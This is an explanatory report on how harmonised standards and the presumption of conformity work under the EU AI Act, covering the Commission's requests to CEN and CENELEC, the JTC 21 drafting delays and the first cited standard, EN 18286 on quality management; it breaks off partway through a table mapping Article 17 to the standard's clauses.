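# Harmonised standards, presumption of conformity and common specifications under the EU AI Act

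## How EU product law makes technical standards evidence of compliance

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and sets product-safety rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. It also places separate duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026) lists OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples. Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system or model and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

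The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) mostly states the results required. A high-risk system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, for instance, but the Act contains no figure for accuracy and no procedure for measuring it. Technical standards are meant to supply that detail. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC (the European standards committees for general and for electrotechnical matters), write them at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Following the standards is voluntary, but once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, the law presumes that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. This presumption of conformity gives providers a strong reason to follow the standards.

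The EU has long used this method for ordinary industrial products. It depends on experts specifying in advance what a compliant product looks like and how to test it, which is harder for AI. No harmonised standard yet exists for the most capable general-purpose models.

### Essential requirements and voluntary standards

The AI Act follows the New Legislative Framework, a template for EU product legislation. Legislators write only the essential requirements, the results a product must achieve to protect health, safety and other public interests. Standards bodies work out technical means of achieving them. Before sale, the product undergoes a conformity assessment to check that it meets the requirements. Depending on the product, the manufacturer does this alone or brings in a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has authorised for the task. After sale, market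 surveillance authorities can demand documents, investigate and order a product off the market.

The template for EU product law comes from the "New Approach" of 1985. Under this approach, legislation would contain only essential requirements and leave technical details to European harmonised standards, as the European Commission explains in its reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in 2025. There are more than 3,600 such standards, according to a Commission text in the files of Europaudvalget (2025), the Danish parliament's committee on EU affairs.

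Standards remain voluntary under this scheme. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the basic law on European standardisation, defines a standard as a technical specification for repeated or continuous application "with which compliance is not compulsory". A manufacturer can use a better method, but it then gives up a ready-made proof of compliance. Without standards, according to Bisconti and Galisai (2026) in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, each AI provider would have to invent its own proof of adequacy, and each assessor would have to judge evidence that is hard to compare across cases. They consider standards decisive in this field because the AI Act's obligations describe outcomes and processes without specifying how to design a system.

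### From the Commission's request to citation

Regulation 1025/2012 defines a harmonised standard as a European standard that a standards organisation adopts at the Commission's request to support EU harmonisation legislation. The Commission starts the process by drafting a standardisation request that sets the subject, the content requirements and a deadline. It must consult the standards organisations and EU-funded bodies that represent small firms, consumers, environmental interests and workers. A committee of member-state representatives then votes on the text.

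The standards organisation has one month to accept or refuse the request. A 2022 amendment reserves that decision to representatives of the national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. Only these representatives can decide to open the new work items that a request calls for, and to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards. Company experts can do much of the drafting but cannot vote on these decisions.

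JTC 21, a joint technical committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards for the AI Act. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society, join through their national standards bodies and work by consensus. Bisconti and Galisai explain that "shall" in a clause marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. The drafters also prepare Annex ZA, a table that maps the clauses of the standard to the articles of the law. During drafting, the national bodies must not publish national standards that would conflict with the work.

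Seven Commission officials were serving as observers and counsellors in JTC 21 when the Commission answered the Ombudsman. They explain the Act to the drafters and flag problems early, but they have no vote and write none of the text.

A finished draft goes to public enquiry, where national standards bodies circulate it and collect comments, which any interested party may submit. After the drafters have dealt with the comments, the national bodies vote on the final text. If they approve it, CEN and CENELEC can publish it as a European standard. This publication has no effect under the AI Act, though it is easy to confuse with the later step that does.

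Next, under Regulation 1025/2012, the Commission and the standards organisations jointly assess whether the document fulfils the original request, and the Commission then decides whether the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. In other fields the Commission has often relied on outside consultants for this review. For the AI Act it chose to use its own staff, mainly in the AI Office, the department that supervises the Act, with help from its Joint Research Centre. The staff apply the checklist written for the consultants. Under this checklist, among other criteria, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible and demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way, and its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the firm's competence or resources.

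These criteria suit a product that behaves the same way in every test. Bisconti and Galisai point out that many AI models can produce different outputs from identical inputs and nominally identical settings. They propose redefining reproducibility as the stability of measured properties within stated limits. That seems workable for an error rate on a known population of cases, but less obviously so when the property being measured is the worst thing a model can do under skilled prompting.

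If the assessment is favourable, the Commission must publish the standard's reference in the Official Journal "without delay". The presumption of conformity starts with this publication, which is called citation. The Commission may also publish a reference with a restriction that excludes part of the standard from this legal effect. A member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection, with reasons, before or after citation if it considers a standard inadequate. The Commission then decides whether to publish, restrict, maintain or withdraw the reference.

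The standards bodies control the text of a standard, and the European Commission decides whether it has legal effect. The Commission said in its reply to the Ombudsman that it may not interfere with the technical substance of a draft if the draft is procedurally sound and matches the essential requirements. It can comment during drafting and refuse or restrict citation at the end, but it cannot correct a weak test itself. If the standards bodies fail to deliver a suitable standard, the Commission may under certain conditions adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications.

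The process is slow, and a replacement for the regulation is now under negotiation. The Commission presented a proposal for a new standardisation regulation on 6 October 2026, a date inferred from The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the proposal contains clearer deadlines and would let interim documents support conformity while the full standard is being prepared. The Commission estimates that the measures would cut the average development time from six years to four, which is still a long time in AI. Parliament and the Council of member-state governments have yet to agree on the text. In December, SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written by three small-business organisations,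 called for stronger representation of small firms. The 2012 regulation governs until a new law applies.

### Why cited standards are part of EU law

In October 2016, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained in *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14) how something written by a private organisation can count as law. The case arose from an Irish dispute over the quality of rock aggregate supplied for a building project. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the harmonised standard for that material, although a private body had written it.

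The Court held that it could. Private experts had drafted the standard, but the Commission had requested it and supervised the work, the essential requirements of an EU directive limited its content, and its legal effects depended on publication of its reference in the Official Journal. The Court therefore treated the standard as a measure implementing EU law. The judgment did not make standards compulsory, but it gave the Commission a duty of care over them, which the Ombudsman's inquiry summarised with the Court's phrase "detailed monitoring". The Commission accepted that responsibility in its reply and reported that, since the ruling, it had moved citations from the Official Journal's communications series to its legislation series.

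In the Commission's view, a standard has no legal effects and is not part of EU law until the Commission cites it, even if the standard is finished. This matters for public access because in March 2024 the Court found in *Public.Resource.Org* an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, a commentary for the open-source policy group OpenForum Europe, Adach (2026) still lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the problems behind the new proposal.

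### Article 40(1) and the two sets of rules

The AI Act's version of the presumption is in Article 40(1). It covers both high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models, which are subject to quite different rules. Systems and models that conform to all or part of a cited harmonised standard are presumed to conform to the corresponding rules "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations".

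The rules for high-risk systems are in Chapter III. A system can be high-risk because of its use, in which case Annex III lists it (biometrics, hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control are examples), or because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that other EU laws in Annex I already regulate. Either way it must meet the requirements of Section 2 of the chapter. Articles 9 to 15 are the substance of that section:

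- risk management (Article 9)
- the quality of training and test data (Article 10)
- technical documentation (Article 11)
- automatic logging (Article 12)
- information for the organisations that use the system (Article 13)
- human oversight (Article 14)
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15)

Article 17 also requires the provider, as an organisation, to run a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for activities such as design, testing and monitoring.

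It is unclear whether the presumption of conformity covers Article 17, because Article 40(1) refers only to Section 2 of the chapter and Article 17 is in Section 3. The recitals of the European Commission's 2025 standardisation request also tie the presumption to Articles 9 to 15. Yet the same request covers Article 17, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that the first AI Act standard to reach the Official Journal, in October 2026, was EN 18286 on quality management, the subject of Article 17. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, also suggests that the presumption extends to Article 17. It requires the Commission to request documents that ease "joint compliance and presumption of conformity" with the AI Act and the product laws of Annex I,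 and that provision refers to both Sections 2 and 3. The legislators evidently expected standards to work for Article 17 as well, though they did not change the wording of Article 40(1).

Chapter V requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and inform the companies that build on the model, among other things. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The evaluations must use standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, so legislators plainly had shared tests in mind. A tester can judge whether a high-risk system under Chapter III is accurate enough for its intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose against which to set a pass mark.

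Article 40(1) would give providers of general-purpose AI models the same presumption of conformity as providers of high-risk systems. It has no practical effect for them yet because, according to the European Parliament's research note, the Commission had still not requested any standard for these models by October 2026. Providers can use a code of practice to show compliance in the meantime, but the recitals of the 2026 amendment state that such codes do not grant a presumption of conformity.

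### How far the presumption reaches

A standard gives a presumption of conformity only if it has been cited, so a provider gets no presumption from following a draft, an uncited European standard or a popular international one. That work may still be useful evidence, but the provider has to persuade an authority that the method is adequate, which it would not have to do if it had followed a cited standard.

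The presumption is also limited to the requirements that the standard covers. The Commission's request divides the high-risk rules among ten subjects, from risk management and data governance to cybersecurity and conformity assessment. A provider that follows a cited standard on logging gets a presumption of conformity only with the logging requirements. Annex ZA maps each clause of a standard to the requirements it covers. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague mapping weakens the presumption and raises the risk of litigation, while a precise one gives providers, assessors and authorities the same clear reference. A standard can also cover a requirement superficially. If it tells a provider to choose suitable accuracy metrics and document the reasons, following it is good evidence that the provider did so but poor evidence that the system is accurate.

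Authorities can also rebut the presumption. In its published questions and answers on AI standards, the European Commission explains that the presumption shifts the burden of proof onto public authorities, who must disprove conformity. The provider must still meet the underlying legal requirements, so an authority that can show that a system fails Article 15 in use may act against it even if the provider fully followed a robustness standard. It is hard to judge how often this would happen. For a complex model, the provider holds most of the evidence, so an authority would need access, expertise and probably its own tests to overturn the presumption.

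The presumption applies only to a system that actually conforms to the standard, so a provider must first be able to show that it did what the standard requires. An authority can challenge the claim at that stage, without having to rebut the presumption. No office issues the presumption, and citation of a standard does not establish that any particular product complies. Notified bodies do issue certificates, but under a separate procedure with its own rules.

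The AI Act contains at least one other shortcut of this type. The 2026 amendment added a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements, to Article 42. A high-risk system that falls under that law and meets its conditions counts as compliant with the cybersecurity part of Article 15. A provider could therefore use a standard to show compliance on accuracy and the Cyber Resilience Act to show compliance on cybersecurity.

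Every provider of a high-risk system must compile technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, and Annex IV of the Artificial Intelligence Act lists its minimum contents. Point 7 requires a list of the cited harmonised standards that the provider has applied in full or in part. A provider that uses its own method and has applied none of these standards must instead describe in detail the solutions it adopted to meet the requirements of Section 2, and list any other relevant standards and technical specifications it used. It therefore has to explain how its engineering meets each requirement, in enough detail for an outsider to check. A large laboratory with its own testing staff can do this, but for a small company it may cost more than it is worth, even though the 2026 amendment allows smaller firms to submit the documentation on a simplified form.

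### When standards decide whether a notified body is needed

For some systems the use of standards has a second consequence. It determines who carries out the conformity assessment.

Applying a harmonised standard does not change the assessment procedure for most of the uses in Annex III. Providers of systems for critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration or the courts (points 2 to 8 of the annex) follow a procedure called internal control, in which they check their own quality management system and documentation without a notified body. Applying a standard still strengthens their evidence of compliance.

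Biometric systems, in point 1 of Annex III, are different. Under Article 43(1) a provider that has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications where they exist, may choose between internal control and an assessment by a notified body, which examines both the quality management system and the technical documentation. The provider loses that choice in four situations, which Article 43(1) lists:

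- Harmonised standards do not exist and common specifications are not available.
- The provider has not applied the harmonised standard, or has applied only part of it.
- Common specifications exist but the provider has not applied them.
- The Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, in which case the notified body is necessary only for the restricted part.

A provider that applies only part of a harmonised standard therefore gets a presumption of conformity for that part under Article 40(1), but if its product is a high-risk biometric system, Article 43(1) still requires it to use a notified body. If there are still no harmonised standards when the rules for Annex III systems start to apply in December 2027, and the Commission has adopted no common specifications, every provider of such a biometric system will need outside assessment. When the customer is a police, immigration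 or asylum authority, or an EU institution, a market surveillance authority does the assessment instead of a commercial notified body.

Article 43(3), which the 2026 amendment rewrote, covers products regulated by the EU safety laws in Section A of Annex I, including the regulations on medical devices and diagnostic tests. The provider follows the conformity assessment procedure in the product's own law, and that assessment also covers the AI Act's Section 2 requirements and the quality management system. A notified body for medical devices can therefore examine the device and its AI together. It may do so under its existing authorisation if the authorities have already checked its independence and competence against certain AI Act criteria. It must also apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

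Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment if it has applied harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. Article 43(3) of the AI Act preserves this option only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements of Section 2 of the Act. The amendment also rules out a stricter reading, under which every such product would need assessment by a notified body simply because it contains a high-risk AI component.

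A manufacturer can use self-assessment only if it follows harmonised standards, or common specifications, that cover all the requirements in Section 2. Suppose the Commission has cited standards for every requirement except robustness. A manufacturer that follows them has a presumption of conformity on the other requirements, but it cannot use self-assessment. By late October 2026 the only finished standard was the one on quality management, which concerns Article 17 rather than Section 2, so no manufacturer could yet have met the condition. The rules for these products do not apply until August 2028, and manufacturers that want to keep self-assessment need the remaining standards, or common specifications in their place, before then.

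## The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC and its missed deadlines

The standards for high-risk AI systems are more than a year and a half late. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025, and it later extended the deadline to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. On 21 October 2026 the European Parliament's research service counted one published harmonised standard and said the rest were still under development.

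### M/593 and M/613

The Commission adopted its original request, M/593, on 22 May 2023. The AI Act was then still a proposal, so CEN and CENELEC had to draft standards for a law whose wording Parliament and the Council could change. The final text appeared in the Official Journal in July 2024, nine months before the standards were due. That September, CEN and CENELEC told the Commission of "significant delays".

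By December the Commission was drafting an amended request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). ETUC runs the newsletter's secretariat, and a task group of JTC 21 reviews its contents. In April 2025, the month of the deadline, ETUC warned of further delays. It expected drafts to start reaching public enquiry over the summer, but none did until the autumn.

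The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), known as M/613, repealed and replaced the earlier request, M/593, although CEN and CENELEC call it an amendment. It kept the scope of M/593, aligned the requirements with the final Act and set a deadline of 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks later. CEN and CENELEC also had two months from notification to submit an updated work programme, so the programme was due at about the same time as the finished standards.

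That deadline seems to have been unrealistic. In September 2025, a JTC 21 presentation to a working party of national officials projected the first standards for the second half of 2026 (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). The slides give the new deadline as August 2026, but the decision and the Parliament's note both give it as August 2025.

M/613 asks for standards on ten subjects:

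1. risk management systems
2. governance and quality of the datasets used to build AI systems
3. record keeping through automatic logging
4. transparency and information for users
5. human oversight
6. accuracy
7. robustness
8. cybersecurity
9. quality management systems for providers, including monitoring after sale
10. conformity assessment

CEN and CENELEC can divide a subject among several standards. For conformity assessment, M/613 also lets them deliver another kind of technical document instead of a harmonised standard.

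M/613 expires on 28 February 2027. A harmonised standard must be based on a Commission request, so the Commission would presumably have to extend or replace M/613 to cover any standard unfinished on that date. This will probably be necessary, because the catalogue entry for the logging draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists a publication date of 30 May 2027.

### How JTC 21 works

DS, the Danish standards body, provides the secretariat of JTC 21, which has five working groups. Working group 1 advises on strategy and looks for gaps and contradictions between the drafts. Working group 2, on operational aspects, writes the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Working group 3, on engineering, deals with datasets, bias and the evaluation of systems that process images or language. Working group 4, on foundational and societal aspects, is responsible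 for the "trustworthiness framework", a family of standards covering logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Working group 5 writes the cybersecurity standard.

The experts are volunteers, so their employers or organisations pay for their time, or they work unpaid in the evenings. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to ETUC. Consumer, trade union and small-business organisations attended alongside the national delegations.

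The committee works by consensus, which in standardisation means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points. This is less than unanimity but much more than a majority. Most of the work is answering written comments. A working group circulates a draft, members comment, and the editor proposes an answer to each comment. A member who disagrees with an answer can file a "reconsideration request", which the group discusses in a meeting.

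ETUC reported in February 2026 that the editor of the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight had circulated a revised version with answers to comments in December 2025. Members had until 4 January to request reconsideration, and the group reviewed their requests on 7 and 9 January, according to the same report. These steps come before public enquiry, which brings another round of comments.

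The Commission also checks the drafts itself. At the Copenhagen meeting, its officials confirmed that they would assess before public enquiry whether each requested standard could qualify for citation. They had already reviewed the cybersecurity draft and listed improvements it would need before it could confer a presumption of conformity. The drafters responded with what ETUC called a comprehensive redrafting. Early review delays the enquiry, but it wastes less work than finishing a standard that the Commission then refuses to cite.

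### Explanations for the delay

M/593 allowed less than two years for work that takes six years on average, according to a Commission figure reported in The Brussels Times. The quality management standard, EN 18286, reached citation in under three and a half years, which is fast by comparison. Much of the lateness therefore comes from an unrealistic deadline. That deadline does not explain why the drafts have also fallen behind the schedules JTC 21 drew up later, when it knew much more about the work.

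The first delay was partly due to the Act's text being finalised late. The Commission acknowledges in the recitals of M/613 that the standards had to reflect the law as adopted, whereas M/593 had followed the proposal. But by the Copenhagen meeting, the final text had been available to the committee for sixteen months, and of the standards written for the Act, only the quality management draft had reached public enquiry.

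The novelty of the subject better explains the later delays. The Commission calls the matters the standards must address "technically complex and novel", and JTC 21 told the Council working party that the standards are the first of their kind. Product standards traditionally deal with injury and damage. In the AI drafts, "harm" also covers interference with fundamental rights, and the logging draft specifies that such interference can be intangible and occur without the person's knowledge. An engineer can use test data to estimate how often a brake will fail, but there is no comparable routine for estimating how often a hiring system will treat applicants unfairly, or for deciding how much of that risk is acceptable.

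M/613 makes the standards harder to write by requiring them to reflect the state of the art, which it defines as a stage of technical capability based on consolidated findings and accepted as good practice. A committee can write down an industry's settled practice if there is one, but otherwise it has to choose a method and persuade everyone else to accept it. A final legal text or a larger committee does not remove this difficulty.

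JTC 21 might have saved time by adopting standards from ISO and IEC, the worldwide counterparts of CEN and CENELEC. ISO and IEC's joint AI committee had published 44 standards by July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's government portal on quality and standards. M/613 permits the adoption of an international standard only if it is compatible with the Act's purpose and approach, including its definitions and the EU's values. In September 2024 ETUC reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC.

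The committee had reason to be cautious, because ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard for AI management systems, does not cover all the Act's quality management requirements. JTC 21 therefore had to write EN 18286 anyway. JTC 21 does share a logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, with the international committee, which leads the work. ETUC expected this standard to support the Act's logging requirements at least in part, and JTC 21 is writing a second logging standard that refers to it. Reusing more international standards would probably have saved some drafting, but JTC 21 would still have had to write the parts specific to the Act.

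Commission officials said in Copenhagen that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise on the committee. JTC 21, however, told the Council in a presentation that interest was high and that many experts new to standards drafting had joined. These accounts are compatible, because a committee can have 200 members and still lack people who understand machine learning, EU product law and the drafting of testable clauses. Cost also limits who can take part. An ETUC speaker said at a January 2026 event that only "professional" standardisers can afford to participate (CEN-CENELEC, 2026).

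These accounts also suit the parties giving them. Complexity and the need for consensus reflect badly on nobody, unlike a shortage of experts, which reflects badly on the standards bodies. The Commission's explanation in Copenhagen left out its own part in the delay. It had based its first request on the proposed Act, then replaced that request with one whose deadline was impossible to meet.

Working group 2 had to review more than 400 reconsideration requests on its risk management draft in late 2025, and the public enquiry on the quality management draft produced 1,288 comments. These figures partly reflect the other causes of delay, since a large committee with many newcomers will often disagree about an unsettled subject. However, under a consensus rule someone has to answer every comment, so wider participation lengthens the process even when it improves the text.

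### The October 2025 measures

On 30 September 2025, according to ETUC, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee their standards programmes, stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request. The pause was to last until the requested standards had been through public enquiry and the working group responsible had dealt with the comments.

At a joint meeting on 14–16 October the boards went further and adopted what they called an exceptional package, intended to make the key standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. It had two main measures:

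- **A small drafting group.** The boards asked JTC 21 to have a few of its already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments.
- **Publication without a formal vote.** If national bodies approved a draft at public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it directly. JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

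Direct publication skips both the revision that normally follows the enquiry and the vote on the revised text. A standard could therefore be published with a serious error that a national body had pointed out when approving the draft. If the Commission cited that version, providers could rely on it for a presumption of conformity until the corrected version replaced it.

Some experts in the working groups objected to the decisions. The committee's chair, the working group convenors and project leaders prepared an implementation plan that took account of their concerns. The boards' reply, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, deals mainly with openness and consensus, which suggests that the objections were about these issues. The boards argued that the drafting group would only consolidate texts, that the working groups would still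 see every draft and that public enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders. They presented the package as temporary and as a balance between timely delivery and inclusiveness.

The reply answers the complaint about access better than the one about influence. Commenting on a nearly finished text gives a working group less control than writing it, and an open enquiry gives participants less influence if nobody has to act on their comments before publication. This matters most for organisations with no vote, such as ETUC. They can give a formal opinion on a draft, but the ETUC speaker in January called this right "nice to have" with "limited teeth". The European Ombudsman was already examining the transparency and inclusiveness of the process.

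Working group 2 had put aside contributions for a catalogue of AI risks so that it could finish the risk management standard sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026.

The quality management draft was the first to try the direct route, but failed. Working group 2 had agreed the text unanimously on 14 October 2025, but the draft missed both approval thresholds at the public enquiry that closed in January 2026. One threshold was based on the number of national members in favour and the other on their weighted populations. The drafters therefore had to deal with the 1,288 comments, partly in a five-day meeting in London in March. The formal vote closed on 11 June, according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The package may have encouraged votes against the draft, because a national body that wanted changes before publication had a reason to withhold approval.

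Other drafts were also delayed. In November 2025 JTC 21 presented a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. The draft on logging, transparency and human oversight was to enter public enquiry on 23 January 2026 and the one on accuracy and robustness on 11 February. By the summer, neither had a recorded enquiry start, though a separate logging draft had one on 28 May. Working group 2 finished its risk management draft in December 2025, but the enquiry version, CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is dated May 2026.

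### What the delay means for companies

Companies need time to apply a standard after publication, since they may have to change how they test, document and monitor their systems. The Act originally applied the high-risk rules from August 2026, which would have left them almost no time. The 2026 amendment moved the date for Annex III systems to December 2027, partly because the standards were missing. A provider that needed a year would still have to get the final texts by December 2026, and so far only the quality management standard is final. If CEN and CENELEC publish the logging standard on the listed date of 30 May 2027, providers will have about six months to apply it. They can prepare from drafts, but the text may change and the Commission may not cite all of it.

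JTC 21 is writing a technical report, prCEN/CLC/TR 18347, to help companies prepare. It describes the expected structure of the standards and the kinds of requirements they will contain. The committee began the report partly because the standards might be late. The report was also unfinished in July 2026.

### The requested standards in late 2026

Sources number the parts of the trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), differently because JTC 21 has reorganised it. Until early 2026 it had two parts, with Part 1 covering logging, transparency and human oversight and Part 2 covering accuracy and robustness. An older Portail Qualité sheet still shows that division. The July 2026 sheet lists logging as Part 1, transparency as Part 2 and human oversight as Part 3, and CEN's catalogue confirms the new Part 1. The July sheet has no part on accuracy or robustness,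 but it lists only major projects. "prEN 18229-2" therefore means accuracy and robustness in older references and transparency in current ones.

The table gives the latest recorded stage of each standard. The Parliament's note confirms that every standard except EN 18286 was still under development on 21 October 2026. The citation date for EN 18286 comes from Digital Policy Alert.

| Subject in M/613 | Standard or draft | Latest recorded stage | Date of record |
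|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228, AI Risk Management | Public enquiry | May 2026 |
| Datasets | prEN 18284, Quality and governance of datasets in AI | Under development; target for submission to the Commission was 15 June 2026 | July 2026 |
| Datasets (bias) | prEN 18283, Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems | Under development; same target | July 2026 |
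| Logging | prEN 18229-1, AI trustworthiness framework – Part 1: Logging | Public enquiry | 28 May 2026 |
| Logging | ISO/IEC 24970, AI system logging (joint project) | Under development; enquiry was due to close on 10 February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2, AI trustworthiness framework – Part 2: Transparency | Under development | July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3, AI trustworthiness framework – Part 3: Human oversight | Under development | July 2026 |
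| Accuracy and robustness | Formerly prEN 18229-2; current number unconfirmed | Working group text due to go to the Commission before enquiry | February 2026 |
| Accuracy (images) | prEN 18281, Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems | Under development | July 2026 |
| Accuracy (language) | ISO/IEC 23282, Evaluation methods for accurate natural language processing systems (joint project) | Under development; committee draft approved with comments by February 2026 | July 2026 |
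| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282, Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems | Under development; redrafted after Commission review | July 2026 |
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026, Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes | Cited in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285, AI Conformity assessment framework | Under development; enquiry planned for February 2026 | July 2026 |

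## The first AI Act standard cited in the Official Journal: EN 18286

EN 18286:2026 is the only standard requested for the AI Act that has been cited in the Official Journal. It covers quality management, so following it is good evidence that a company works in an orderly way, but much weaker evidence that a particular system is accurate or fair.

### From public enquiry to citation

The standards bodies approved the project in October 2024, according to Smith's newsletter article *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. National standards bodies could vote and comment during the public enquiry, which ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. Another 17 organisations with partner or liaison status could comment, including ETUC, the consumer group ANEC and Equinet, the European network of equality bodies.

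EN 18286 then went to a formal vote instead of directly to publication. CEN uses the prefix "FprEN" for a final draft sent to that vote (CEN, *Formal Vote*). The Serbian standards body lists FprEN 18286 with a ballot opening on 14 May 2026 (ISS, 2026), and CEN's catalogue records that the vote closed on 11 June.

Fewer standards will have this second vote. CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* describes reforms, starting in the fourth quarter of 2026, that make direct publication the default after a successful enquiry. A formal vote will be needed only if the committee makes technical changes that cannot wait for a later revision.

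CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) dates the approval of EN 18286 to June, while Digital Policy Alert records its adoption on 12 July. The later date is probably when the standard was formally ratified, a step that follows a successful vote.

BSI, the UK's national standards body, published its edition on 23 July. CEN's members must adopt European standards unaltered as national standards, even in countries such as the UK where the AI Act is not law. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) said that the standard provided a presumption of conformity. This was premature because the Commission had not yet cited the standard. The citation came on 14 October, when Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 appeared in the Official Journal. The Commission announced it on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea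 publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

### What the standard requires of a provider

The enquiry draft of October 2025, which the drafters later revised, uses "quality" to mean compliance with the AI Act. In ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, quality includes meeting customers' expectations. Under the draft, a hiring tool that employers love could therefore have poor quality if it does not comply with the Act.

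Under EN 18286, the provider first identifies the legal requirements that apply to its AI systems throughout their life cycle. It then decides which systems the quality management system will cover and writes a compliance strategy. The strategy must address the quality management system, the requirements of Section 2, data management, post-market monitoring and serious incidents. Later clauses cover management responsibilities, staff competence, design and testing, suppliers, changes to systems and the correction of faults.

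The draft lets the provider meet each requirement in Section 2 with cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards or its own technical solutions, alone or in combination. In one of the draft's examples, a maker of AI fall detectors relies on a method it developed itself after an in-depth risk assessment. The draft also has no normative references, which are other documents that a user must apply to conform. This helps explain how JTC 21 could finish EN 18286 before the standards on risk, data and accuracy, and why a provider can apply it while those are still missing.

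EN 18286 took its definitions of harm, risk, severity and fundamental rights from prEN 18228, the risk management standard, which was then only a working draft. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but severity need not be a number. For fundamental rights, severity depends on factors such as the nature of the harm, how many people it affects, whether it is reversible and whether children are at risk. Two companies could weigh these factors differently and reach different conclusions about the same hiring tool while both following the standard. This fits poorly with the Commission's criterion that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, although an assessor can at least examine each company's written reasons.

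Annex A of the draft describes how to consult interested parties about fundamental rights, but the annex is informative, so it doesn't create an obligation. A note to the definition of verification lists further possibilities, including real-world tests and review by independent experts. These are also optional because the note uses "can".

### Differences from ISO/IEC 42001

Many companies already use ISO/IEC 42001, but it is not among the standards meant to support the AI Act. According to Smith, the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the final Act.

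ISO/IEC 42001 has a wider audience than EN 18286, which is for providers, mainly those putting high-risk systems on the market. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* applies to any organisation that provides or uses products or services involving AI, so a bank that only buys AI software could apply it.

The two standards also differ in how much choice they leave to the user. An organisation applying ISO/IEC 42001 selects controls, or safeguards, from a list. Smith writes that a harmonised standard cannot give providers this kind of arbitrary choice. EN 18286 instead takes its objectives from the Act. A company could run an excellent management system under ISO/IEC 42001 and still have no procedure for reporting a serious incident to the authority the Act specifies.

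Companies that have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 need not start again, because an annex maps the draft's clauses to that standard. JTC 21 is also processing ISO/IEC 42001 for adoption as a European standard, with a listed publication date of January 2028, but adopting it this way would not by itself give a presumption of conformity.

### Annex ZA and the limits of coverage

The legal effect of EN 18286 depends on its Annex ZA. Under the usual wording of CEN's standard form for this annex, only the normative clauses listed in the table can give a presumption of conformity, and only within the scope of the standard. The form's table also has a remarks column where drafters can note that a clause covers a requirement only in part.

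Most of the subjects in Article 17(1) have an obvious counterpart in the enquiry draft, and the following table pairs them. The last column lists related duties that a company cannot fulfil just by having a procedure.

| Subject in Article 17(1) | Clauses of the enquiry draft on that subject | Related duty that remains |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Compliance strategy, including changes to systems | 4.4, 9.3 | Carrying out the conformity assessment (Article 43) |
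| (b)–(d) Design, development, testing and validation | 8.3, 8.4 | Reaching appropriate accuracy and robustness (Article 15) |
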